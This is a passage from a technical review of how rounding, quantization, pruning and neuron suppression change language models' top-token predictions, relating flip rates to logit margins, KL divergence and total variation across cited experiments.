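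Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a similar concentration in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran each text alone and then in a batch of 32, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. In FP16, the top token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions, all with a margin below 0.05. Only 4.3% of predictions had such a small margin, and more than 95% of those kept the same top token. The largest change in the gap between the two leading tokens was 0.086. No top token changed when they ran the texts alone a second time, so batching caused the differences.

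They then changed the margins by fine-tuning a model with a penalty that applied whenever the two leading logits were closer together than twice the measured rounding error. This reduced the number of flips by 35% but lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The result is more direct evidence than a correlation that the margin matters, because the training changed the margins while the rounding errors stayed about the same size. The remaining flips occurred at the same margins as before, with a median of 0.125, so the training left fewer predictions near a tie but did not change how large a margin the rounding errors could overcome.

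Du and colleagues compared the change in the logits with the margin. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and FP16, and the two outputs diverged on 59. Where they first diverged, the margin was 0.039, against 5.733 at the matching points in the outputs that agreed. A small margin is expected where the top token changes. But the overall change in the logits was slightly smaller in the diverging cases (4.93) than in the agreeing ones (5.56), so larger errors did not set the diverging cases apart. In 30 of the 59 cases, the two leading logits were exactly equal in BF16, which cannot represent very small differences.

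The flip rates in these experiments apply only to rounding errors, which are not aimed at any particular answer, and Wu and Xu tested one model on the first token of short prompts. Switching off neurons linked to a fact may push that fact's answer down much more consistently. This intervention must meet the same exact condition to change the greedy token, but it may do so more or less often than rounding errors that change the logits equally.

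### What a flip implies about the distribution

A change in the top token shows that the distribution changed substantially only if the model was confident beforehand. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) relies on this link between output and distribution to test which retrieved documents influence a model's answer. The system deletes one document, generates the answer again and checks whether the text or its citations changed. The researchers would have preferred to measure the KL divergence between the token distributions with and without the document, but their software did not provide token probabilities.

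They prove a minimum for that divergence. Suppose the chosen token had a probability of at least 1 − ε before the deletion, with ε below one half, and a different token wins afterwards. The old token can then have at most one half, since the new winner has at least as much. The old token has therefore lost at least ½ − ε, and total variation is at least that large. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that the KL divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the total variation. It follows that

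KL divergence ≥ 2(½ − ε)²

If the old top token started at a probability of 0.9, it must lose at least 0.4 for a flip to occur, which implies a divergence of at least 0.32 nats. The minimum divergence is 0.02 nats if the token started at 0.6, and zero if it started at 0.5. A flip between two nearly tied tokens therefore gives almost no information about the size of the shift.

The output distribution can change without changing the top token. In Faizan and Alharthi's example, one token falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while its only rival rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.226 nats (the paper prints 0.092, an arithmetic slip), but the greedy token stays the same. They therefore warn that an unchanged answer does not prove that the deleted document had no effect on the model's output distribution.

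Using the runner-up's probability as well gives the exact minimum. *Unmask the State* (2026), a study of models that fill in masked tokens, proves that the flip with the smallest KL divergence moves probability only between the leader and its competitor. At the boundary, both tokens have the average of their two starting probabilities, and all other tokens keep theirs. The divergence is then

p ln(2p/(p + q)) + q ln(2q/(p + q))

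The smallest shift that would tie Ottawa and Toronto puts both at a probability of 0.375 and has a KL divergence of 0.145 nats. For two tokens at 0.40 and 0.35, the minimum is 0.0017 nats. The 0.226-nat shift that left the confident prediction unchanged is about 135 times as large as the smallest shift that would tie this closer pair. A KL divergence below the minimum for a given prediction rules out a change in the top token, but the top token may stay the same even when the divergence is larger.

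Reversing the order of the two distributions changes the minimum slightly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) gives a formula for a family of divergences, and it also uses only the two largest probabilities. For KL divergence with the post-intervention distribution first, the formula reduces to −ln(1 − p − q + 2√(pq)), or 0.163 nats for Ottawa and Toronto. The closest tie under this measure is the tie at 0.35, where Ottawa's logit falls by half the margin and Toronto's rises by the same amount.

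### Disturbances inside the model

The margin describes how far logits must move, but many interventions act on values earlier in the network. For the last of these values, the vector that the model multiplies by each token's own vector to produce the logits, the distance to a tie has a simple form. The shortest change to it that makes the leader and the runner-up tie has a length of

margin / distance between the two tokens' vectors

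Two predictions with the same margin can differ in how much the final vector must change before the top token does. If the top two tokens' vectors are close together, a change in the final vector shifts both logits by similar amounts, so it takes a larger change to reverse their order.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a related measure that covers the whole vocabulary, the Token Constraint Bound. The paper's title at the ICLR 2026 conference was *How Stable is the Next Token?* The bound estimates how far the final vector can move before the probabilities change by more than a chosen tolerance ε, where the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all token probabilities:

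bound = ε / √(Σ p(v)² × ‖w(v) − μ‖²)

Here w(v) is the vector of token v, μ is the probability-weighted average of all token vectors, and ‖w(v) − μ‖ is the distance between them. The square root measures how strongly the probabilities respond to a small change in the final vector. Low-probability tokens hardly affect it, because the formula squares their probabilities.

The formula limits how much the probabilities can change. It does not measure the distance to a change in the top token, although Liu and colleagues describe the bound as the disturbance a model can withstand before its leading prediction changes significantly. If there are only two tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the distance to a tie is zero and the slightest push can change the greedy choice. The bound, however, is still 36% of its value for a split of 0.9 to 0.1.

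The researchers' tests on Llama-3.1-8B show the same limitation. On 360 prompts where the model was confident, the bound tended to rise with the margin (a correlation of 0.62). On 309 more varied prompts, it tended to fall as the margin rose (−0.40) and correlated strongly with the number of tokens sharing the probability (0.95). When many tokens have small probabilities, a disturbance changes each only slightly, so the bound is large even though the top two may be nearly tied. The researchers also set the tolerance to 1 throughout, but the formula is an approximation for small changes, and 1 is not small on a scale where two probability distributions can differ by at most √2. The values are therefore useful for comparing predictions but do not guarantee that a disturbance of a given size is safe.

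The bound contains information that the probabilities lack. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues moved the vectors of ten competing tokens closer together or further apart while keeping every probability, and so the margin, the same. On 90% of prompts, clustering the vectors raised the bound and spreading them out lowered it.

An answer can be wrong even when both the bound and the margin are large. Llama-3.1-8B correctly solved a problem about a worker who trims branches, but got it wrong when the researchers added the irrelevant detail that he works seven days a week. The bound still rose from 8.2 to 47.0, and the margin from 3.25 to 5.23. With another prompt for the same problem, the model was wrong with a margin of 11.29, which made its top token about 80,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

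## Knowledge neurons: large relative changes, few changed answers

The best-known experiments on suppressing neurons linked to particular answers were done in 2021 and 2024 on BERT, a 2018 model that newer systems have superseded. They led to a dispute over whether neurons that strongly influence an answer also contain the knowledge behind it.

### Finding the neurons for a fact

BERT has 12 layers, each with a feed-forward network of 3,072 neurons. For a given text, each neuron has an activation, a number that multiplies that neuron's fixed vector. The network outputs the sum of the multiplied vectors, so setting an activation to zero removes that neuron's vector from the sum. Dai and colleagues proposed that a handful of these neurons express each fact, and called them knowledge neurons.

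They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, they moved its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step they calculated the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the correct word changes as the activation changes. The score is the average gradient multiplied by the normal activation. With w for the normal activation and P(w) for the probability of the correct word at that activation, this method, called integrated gradients, approximates

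score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

The second equality holds because adding up a slope along a path gives the total change from one end to the other. The exact score is therefore how much the answer's probability would fall if the researchers set that one neuron to zero. If this would lower the probability of "Ottawa" from 0.60 to 0.50, the neuron's score is 0.10.

For each sentence, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They repeated this for several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that appeared in most of them. They started with a cut-off of 70% of the wordings and adjusted it until each relation, such as "capital", had two to five neurons per fact on average. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact out of 36,864. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different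 relations.

### Suppressing, amplifying and rewriting

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct word by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues tested a similar number of neurons chosen only for their high activation. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

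The contrast shows that the method finds influential neurons, but the selection rule partly guarantees this result. Unlike the comparison method, it selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the answer. The new information from the experiment is the size of the effect when several neurons change together.

Neither experiment counts changed answers, and an average over thousands of facts does not show how many of them crossed the margin.

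A separate experiment measured how often the answer changed. For each relation, the researchers took ten facts that BERT already answered correctly and tried to replace the answer with another of the same type, such as one city with another. They edited the neurons' output vectors by subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended answer in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers, none of them to the intended one.

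This intervention is much stronger than suppression because it also promotes a chosen alternative answer. Even so, about half of the original answers remained. The result is also weak evidence about what the neurons contained before the edit. An output vector affects the prediction in proportion to the neuron's activation, so a new vector has a large effect wherever the neuron is active on the prompt, regardless of the old vector. The test shows that these neurons are good places to intervene to control the answer.

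In a third experiment, the researchers erased the output vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often for a relation. They measured the effect by perplexity, the reciprocal of the typical probability that a model gives the right token. For places of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996. If these figures refer to the answer word, its typical probability fell from about 0.07% to 0.03%. The relative change is large, but BERT would seldom have given those answers even before the erasure.

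### The reassessment with grammar

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is correct and the other is wrong in a single grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The search found only two neurons, one for "this" and "that" and one for "these" and "those". It selected the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for "this" or "that".

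Setting the plural neuron to zero significantly lowered the probability of every plural word tested, including "two" and "several", which were not used in the search. It raised the probability of most singular words. Setting the singular neuron to zero had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. By these measures, grammatical number was about as localized as the facts in the 2021 study.

The researchers then checked how often BERT still gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one.

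| BLiMP test | Example | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular noun | those horses | 100% | 94.8% |
| Irregular noun | those oases | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| With an adjective | these gray books | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Adjective and irregular noun | that purple octopus | 97.4% | 95.4% |

In the first test, every pair started in the right order, so the fall means 5.2% of the choices reversed. The other falls are net figures, which may include some pairs that moved from wrong to right. All four tests compare only the two supplied forms, not the whole vocabulary.

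### From few reversals to "not knowledge"

Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons hold patterns of token use, not knowledge. Part of their argument is that if a few neurons stored a piece of knowledge, editing them should change the model's answer, but it seldom does. Information is therefore concentrated in these neurons, but the rest of the model determines the answer.

The BLiMP results support the claim that editing seldom changes the answer, at least for suppression and for grammar. For facts, the researchers cite *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which reports reliability of 1.66% to 47.86% for attempts to give two larger models new answers by editing knowledge neurons. Reliability is the share of edited facts for which the new answer becomes the most probable. An edit that changes the answer to something other than the intended one counts as a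 failure, so these figures are comparable with the 34.4% in the 2021 rewriting test, not with the 5.2% of reversed choices.

The same table from Yao and colleagues also gives the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same, from which the share that changed follows:

| Model and question set | Intended answer achieved | Unrelated answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, ZsRE | 22.51% | 83.57% |
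| GPT-J, ZsRE | 11.34% | 9.97% |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | 47.86% | 42.90% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 1.66% | 41.72% |

In three of the four rows, the edits changed at least 40% of unrelated answers but rarely produced the intended answer. This suggests that reliability was low more because the edits were poorly targeted than because the shifts were too small to cross the margin. ROME, which also edits feed-forward weights, exceeded 99% reliability on GPT-J, so the low figures do not reflect a general limit of such edits.

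An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the neurons do not store the knowledge. Suppose the right answer leads the next most likely answer by 3 logits, and ten groups of neurons each contribute 0.3 of that lead. Removing any one group leaves a lead of 2.7, so the answer stays the same. If a group counted as storing part of the fact only when removing it changed the answer, none of the ten would count, even though together they account for the whole lead.

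The small number of reversals does refute the stronger claim that the identified neurons alone control the choice. If the number neurons were the only source of BERT's preference for "those horses", removing them would leave the two forms roughly tied, and accuracy would fall to around 50%, but it stayed at 94.8%. For most pairs, then, these neurons do not control the choice alone, though they may still contribute to it.

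The other part of the argument does not depend on whether answers flip. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that occurs more often with plural nouns, although "scattered rioting" is also grammatical. This is better evidence that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. It does not show that neurons linked to facts work the same way.

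*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) also argues that a neuron can influence an answer without storing the fact, but bases this on a different result. Balogh applied the 2021 scoring method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and set the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt to zero. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". This would be odd if each neuron stored a particular fact. Balogh compares them to highway signs that direct traffic.

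The test is small and covers one layer, but it shows that a high-ranking neuron need not support the answer when researchers suppress it as part of a group. A positive score means that zeroing that neuron alone lowers the probability, so the rise in probability must come from negatively scored neurons, approximation error in the scores, or effects that appear only when 20 neurons change together.

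### Small share, duplication or wide margin

The flip rate can be low because the suppressed neurons contribute only a small share of the answer's margin over the alternatives, other components duplicate or replace their contribution, or the margin was very wide to begin with. Niu and colleagues report accuracy and average changes in probability but not starting margins, so their data cannot separate these causes. Wide margins would produce accuracy near 100%, but accuracy measures only how often the correct form is more probable, not by how much.

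Chen and colleagues found some evidence for duplication in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. They looked for pairs of neurons in which suppressing either one alone hardly lowered the probability of the right answer, but suppressing both lowered it a great deal. They concluded that both neurons in such a pair store the same fact and that the model needs at least one of them.

The same pattern can occur without duplication. Consider an answer with a probability of 0.99 and two unrelated neurons, each of which adds 2 to its log-odds. Suppressing one lowers the probability to 0.93, a loss of 6%. Suppressing both lowers it to 0.64, a loss of 35%. Each suppression lowers the log-odds by the same amount, but the first has little effect on the probability because it starts near 1. Researchers who measure only the answer's probability can therefore mistake a wide lead for duplication.

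Measuring the margin for every combination of neurons removes this ambiguity. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* did so for groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 possible subsets. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capitals labeled A and B. Setting all 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. No subset removed even half the margin. The individual effects added up almost exactly, so there was no sign that neurons in the group compensated for one another. Most of the margin here came from outside the group.

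That experiment also exposed a problem with setting neurons to zero. When the researcher replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them removed a general signal that the answer depended on, but apparently no information specific to Paris. A comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this. The objection applies less directly to the 2021 experiment, because facts from different relations shared few neurons, but that study did not try substituting activations from other facts.

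A second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The researcher copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This put the intermediate answer, Simba, ahead of the correct answer, Scar. Across three models with one to two billion parameters, the same procedure reversed the order in 28 of 32 questions, while using random neurons never did. The four exceptions had starting margins of at least 4.6.

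For 17 of the 28 questions, either of two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could reverse the order. These included 13 of the 15 questions with margins below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Whether a group appears to contain spare neurons therefore seems to depend partly on the size of the margin, although the researcher chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

Neurons outside the suppressed group can also offset the effect of suppressing it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they replaced the activations of one or two neurons with the values those neurons take for the opposite verdict. The right verdict's average lead over the wrong one fell by 53% to 57% but remained positive in all four models. In Llama-3-8B, replacing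 the activation of a single neuron cut the lead from about 3.9 to 1.8 logits.

The researchers then examined 81 later units linked to words such as "true" or "false". They identified 52 of them as counterweights, which push against the right verdict in the unmodified model and push less as the main neurons' signal weakens. This offsets part of the loss, so the measured loss understates how much the main neurons contributed. Ahmad and colleagues describe the offset as a weakening of existing opposition, not as backup neurons switching on.

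For BERT, the published figures rule out the possibility that the knowledge neurons alone control the answer, but they are consistent with all three explanations. The later experiments show partial control in the capital questions, offsetting units in the true-or-false task, and a link between wide margins and resistance to change in the two-step questions. They don't establish which explanation accounts for the BLiMP results.

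### Newer models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's internal processes can be described with about as few neurons as features extracted by a separately trained network. In newer models, small interventions still often shift probabilities more than answers, but suppressing enough of the right neurons can change most answers.

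Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, report both measures. They searched six models for neurons that raised the probability of true answers and lowered that of false ones, then set those neurons to zero. On TruthfulQA, where each question offered one true and one false answer, the probability of the true answer fell by 22.10% on average. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points, with large differences between models:

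| Model | Neurons suppressed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67% | 58.59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55% | 49.90% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76% | 49.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15% | 43.31% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06% | 50.04% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89% | 49.35% |

Guessing would give 50% on this test, and most of the models started not far above that. OLMo-2-7B was already close to chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall, even if many individual answers changed. On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, suppressing the same 655 neurons lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 50.81% to 28.13%. The gap between probability and accuracy in this study therefore comes partly from the test format.

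The effect also depends on the number of suppressed neurons. *RACE* (2026) suppressed increasing shares of the neurons linked to programming in every layer of Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on the coding test HumanEval+ fell from 83.54% to 82.93% with 0.1% of the neurons suppressed, to 40.24% with 0.5% and to 1.22% with 1%. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) found similar thresholds, with accuracy starting to fall between 10 and 100 suppressed neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and between 100 and 1,000 in two Qwen3 models. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that deactivating more of the neurons for a relation impaired recall of more facts. These results are consistent with many neurons each contributing part of an answer's lead.

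In some cases, suppressing very few neurons is enough to change the answer. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that suppressing ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B reduced the share of 200 false claims it corrected from 51.5% to zero. In another test with the same model, suppressing one neuron changed the response to one prompt and suppressing another changed the response to two, but suppressing both changed the response to five. This could happen without any interaction between the neurons, because two effects that are each too small to overcome a margin may exceed it when added together.

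Even a single neuron can produce this effect if the intervention is strong enough. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to a particular person or place. They multiplied the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3, which changes it four times as much as setting it to zero. A score based on the log-probabilities of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, where zero corresponds to an unfamiliar name, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found similarly selective effects for 131 of 200 people and places, though this figure counts shifts in log-probability, not changed answers. The effects were weaker in other models.

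## How many answers change across a whole test set

The number of answers that change across a test set depends on how many items have margins small enough for the shift to overcome. The same intervention can therefore change many answers in one test set and few in another, even if the two sets have the same average margin.

### Counting the items near a tie

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with margins spread evenly from 0 to 5, so that each unit of margin contains 200 questions, or 20% of the test. An intervention changes the gap between the two leading answers by 0.1 on every question. It widens the gap on half of them and narrows it on the other half, regardless of the margin. Only the 20 questions with a margin below 0.1 can flip, and the gap narrows on about ten of these. The flip rate is therefore 1%. In general, for small shifts,

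flip rate ≈ density of margins at zero × average size of the shift / 2

The density of margins at zero, 0.2 here, is the share of items per unit of margin right next to a tie. We divide by two because a shift that widens the gap cannot cause a flip. The shifts need not all be the same size. If half the questions shift by 0.05 and the other half by 0.15, the expected number of flips is 2.5 plus 7.5, again ten.

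The average margin does not appear in the formula. These three invented tests have the same average margin and undergo the same shift of 0.1:

| Margins of the 1,000 questions | Average margin | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|
| All between 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Half between 0 and 1, half between 4 and 5 | 2.5 | 25 |

Converting an average change in probability into a number of changed answers therefore requires knowing the distribution of margins. A 29% fall in Ottawa's probability corresponded to a 0.70 drop in its logit. If the leading answer's logit dropped by that much on every question and no other logit changed, 140 answers would change in the test with evenly spread margins and none in the test with margins between 2 and 3.

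### A test on 802 altered models

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Beatriz Almeida Felicio tested the formula on 802 altered copies she made of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the methods either stored numbers in fewer bits (quantization) or set some weights to zero (pruning). Others removed whole layers or added random noise to the weights.

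Each copy processed the same fixed texts as the original model, under teacher forcing. Felicio recorded the share of token positions where the copy's most probable token differed from the original's. The texts came from five collections: school mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions, a mixture of mathematics problems and knowledge questions machine-translated into Portuguese, Wikipedia excerpts that the models had continued, and original Wikipedia text.

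The formula assumes that shifts narrow the gap as often as they widen it. Among positions with a margin below 1, the gap narrowed 50.4% of the time in the median copy. Felicio then put the measured density of margins and average shift into the formula. The typical result was within 9% of the actual flip rate in every collection.

### Why flips grow as the square root of KL divergence

Reports on compressed models usually give the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over tokens, and not the shift in the margin. The two grow at different rates. If only Ottawa's logit falls, small shifts have these effects:

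| Fall in Ottawa's logit | Fall in the margin | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.0049 |

Doubling a small shift doubles the change in the margin and the total variation but quadruples the KL divergence. KL divergence has a smooth minimum of zero where the two distributions are equal, so near that point it grows with the square of the shift. The number of flipped answers grows in proportion to the shift itself, and so roughly with the square root of KL divergence.

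Felicio fitted the flip rate to a power of KL divergence for each combination of model and text collection. The exponents ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, close to the predicted one half. The nine types of compression and noise alter a model in very different ways, but they followed almost the same curve, with average deviations of at most 5.5%. Removing layers deviated most, causing about 5% fewer flips than expected from its KL divergence.

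The flip rate therefore falls by a smaller proportion than KL divergence does. For example, Google released versions of its Gemma-3 models trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Compared with ordinary 4-bit rounding, these versions had 29% to 57% of the KL divergence from the original models, but 55% to 77% of the flip rate.

### Why KL divergence misleads across texts

The relationship between KL divergence and flip rate differs between models and texts. At an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats, Felicio's coefficients give a flip rate of 1.3% for one combination of model and text and 5.7% for another. For a single model, changing only the text altered the coefficient by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

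Most of this variation comes from averaging KL divergence over tokens before taking the square root. Consider two texts of 100 tokens, both with an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has a KL divergence of 0.01, so the square root at each token is 0.1. In the second, four tokens have a KL divergence of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the square root is 0.5 at those four tokens and averages only 0.02 over the whole text. If the chance of a flip at each token is proportional to the square root of its KL divergence, we should expect five times as many flips in the first text.

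The model is almost certain of most tokens in mathematics solutions, so they resemble the text with a few large changes. In original Wikipedia text, uncertainty is spread more evenly across tokens, so the same average KL divergence comes with more flips.

Felicio checked how often this would mislead someone comparing two compressed models. She took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence:

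| Pairs compared | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text collection | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different text collections | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and text collections | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence is therefore reliable for ranking compression methods tested on the same model and texts, but much less reliable for comparing figures from separate reports.

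### Why total variation is close to the flip rate

Across the 802 copies, the flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. If a compressed model has an average total variation of 2%, roughly 2% of its greedy tokens will differ from the original's.

When margins are evenly spread, the average total variation equals the flip rate, as the case of two possible answers shows. If the leading answer has probability p and the margin between the two logits changes by a small amount d, about p(1 − p) × d of probability moves. This is d/4 at a tie and almost nothing when p is close to 1. The factor p(1 − p) is also the rate at which p rises as the margin grows. Since p rises from ½ at a tie towards 1 at large margins, adding up p(1 − p) over all margins gives ½. The average total variation is therefore the density of margins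 times the average size of the shift, divided by two, which is also the expression for the flip rate.

In the invented test with margins from 0 to 5, the flip rate is 1%, and the average total variation would be 0.99% if every question had two possible answers. All the flips are among the 20 questions closest to a tie, but the total variation comes from small changes on hundreds of questions.

Real text differs from this case in two ways that largely cancel. Large margins are less common than small ones, so fewer positions add to total variation when their top token cannot change, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds to total variation without changing the top token and lowers the ratio. Over all copies, the ratio was 1.00 on mathematics problems and 1.21 on original Wikipedia text.

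This pattern holds across many positions but not necessarily at each one, because probability can move among minor tokens without causing a flip. Felicio proves a looser relationship, that a position can flip only if its total variation is at least half the difference in probability between the leader and the runner-up. Ottawa leads Toronto by 0.45, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.225. The proof also gives an upper limit on the flip rate of a whole text, but the altered models' flip rates were typically only 16% of that limit. The ratio is close to 1 because compression shifts logits much as random noise does. Felicio simulated random noise on the original models' logits and predicted the ratio with an average error of about 4%.

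The regularity is useful in speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model keeps them as long as they match its greedy choices. For two large models, total variation measured on fixed text predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL divergence had errors of 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and about 18% to 22% on code.

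### Where these relations fail

The square-root relation holds up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats, which covers models rounded to 5 to 8 bits and most 4-bit models. Above that, flips are more common than the relation predicts. With weights rounded to 2 bits, KL divergence reaches 8 to 18 nats and 94% to 100% of the top tokens change. The flip rate can hardly rise further, while KL divergence can keep growing, so no power of KL divergence can describe the flip rate. Total variation, like the flip rate, cannot exceed 1, and the ratio between the two changed by at most 25%.

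Felicio also wrote down predictions before generating a sixth collection of texts, made up of Python programs. For all eight models tested, flips still grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence, and the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05. But the compression methods no longer followed one KL curve, with a typical deviation of 7.5% and a maximum of 43%. Pruning half the weights caused more flips than expected from its KL divergence, because it spread the changes more evenly over the tokens. The typical deviation was only 2.7% when flips were measured against total variation.

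Felicio ran another test on three new models, again fixing her predictions in advance. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed within the earlier range for 37 of the 38 copies that ran on production software or that a developer had released already compressed. On code, however, the median ratio for Mistral-Nemo was 0.91, below the range she had predicted.

The relation may not hold at all for shifts that do not resemble random noise. Felicio warns that it needs to be checked separately for fine-tuned models. It also needs to be checked when researchers suppress neurons selected because they support a particular answer, which none of her copies involved.

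### Shifts in one direction

If an intervention narrowed the gap by 0.1 on every question in the evenly spread test, all 20 questions with a margin below 0.1 would flip instead of about ten. The formula for this case doesn't divide by two.

Irrelevant text can cause such a one-sided shift. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They found that the logit difference between "yes" and "no" with the passage was close to a straight-line function of the difference without it:

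new difference ≈ a × old difference + b

For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about which objects an image contains, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. The new difference is zero when the old one is 1.05/0.55, or 1.91. The line therefore predicts that "yes" answers with a lead below 1.91 change to "no", while "no" answers stay the same.

The direction of change was clearest with a prompt in which the passage was called possibly related to the image. On a broad set of visual questions, 42.0% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers changed, almost all from "yes" to "no", since the share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 percentage points.

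A straight line can also describe the effect of quantization on margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed in 2026 that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size and adds a constant, and they used this to predict flip rates in 16 language models. Proportional shrinking alone cannot change an answer, because a positive margin stays positive, so the flips must come from the constant or from items that depart from the line.

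*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested this idea on a small model that chooses among fixed options and found almost no shrinking. Instead, rounding lowered the margins by roughly the same amount across items, from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits, and the scatter around the line also grew. A line fitted on half of the items predicted the flip rate of the other half to within 1.3 percentage points. Compression may therefore affect margins almost symmetrically when it is mild but lower them when it is severe.

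### Flips behind a stable accuracy

A flip rate shows how many answers changed, but not whether they got better or worse. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had almost the same KL divergence and flip rate on mathematics problems. One was 33.3 percentage points less accurate than the original, and the other was 4.8 points more accurate.

Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this in compressed language models and measured it by counting "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They applied six quantization schemes to several models and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the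 flip counts on multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40%.

Random disturbances correct about as many answers as they spoil. This may seem odd, because most models in these tests start with more right answers than wrong ones. Also, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to margins, the differences in probability between the best and second-best options. Margins are usually smaller when a model is wrong. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama-2-70B's margin was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

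At these two rates, a model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 became right, the model would gain about 26 right answers, so its accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points even though 83 answers had changed. This example uses one half, rather than the one in three expected by chance, because the correct option is often a model's second choice when its answer is wrong.

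Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because a fall in one token's log-probability can offset a rise in another's. Dutta and colleagues found that the changes quantization made to the correct tokens' log-probabilities resembled symmetric noise, which would leave their average almost unchanged.

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) counted every type of change in two recent models from Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Both models pick one option from a fixed list, for example to classify a customer's request. This table shows changes on 31,275 questions after reducing the weights from 16 bits to Q8_0, an 8-bit format, or to Q4_K_M or NVFP4, which are 4-bit formats.

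| Model and format | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, Q8_0 | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 |
| 9B, Q4_K_M | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 |
| 9B, NVFP4 | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −297 |
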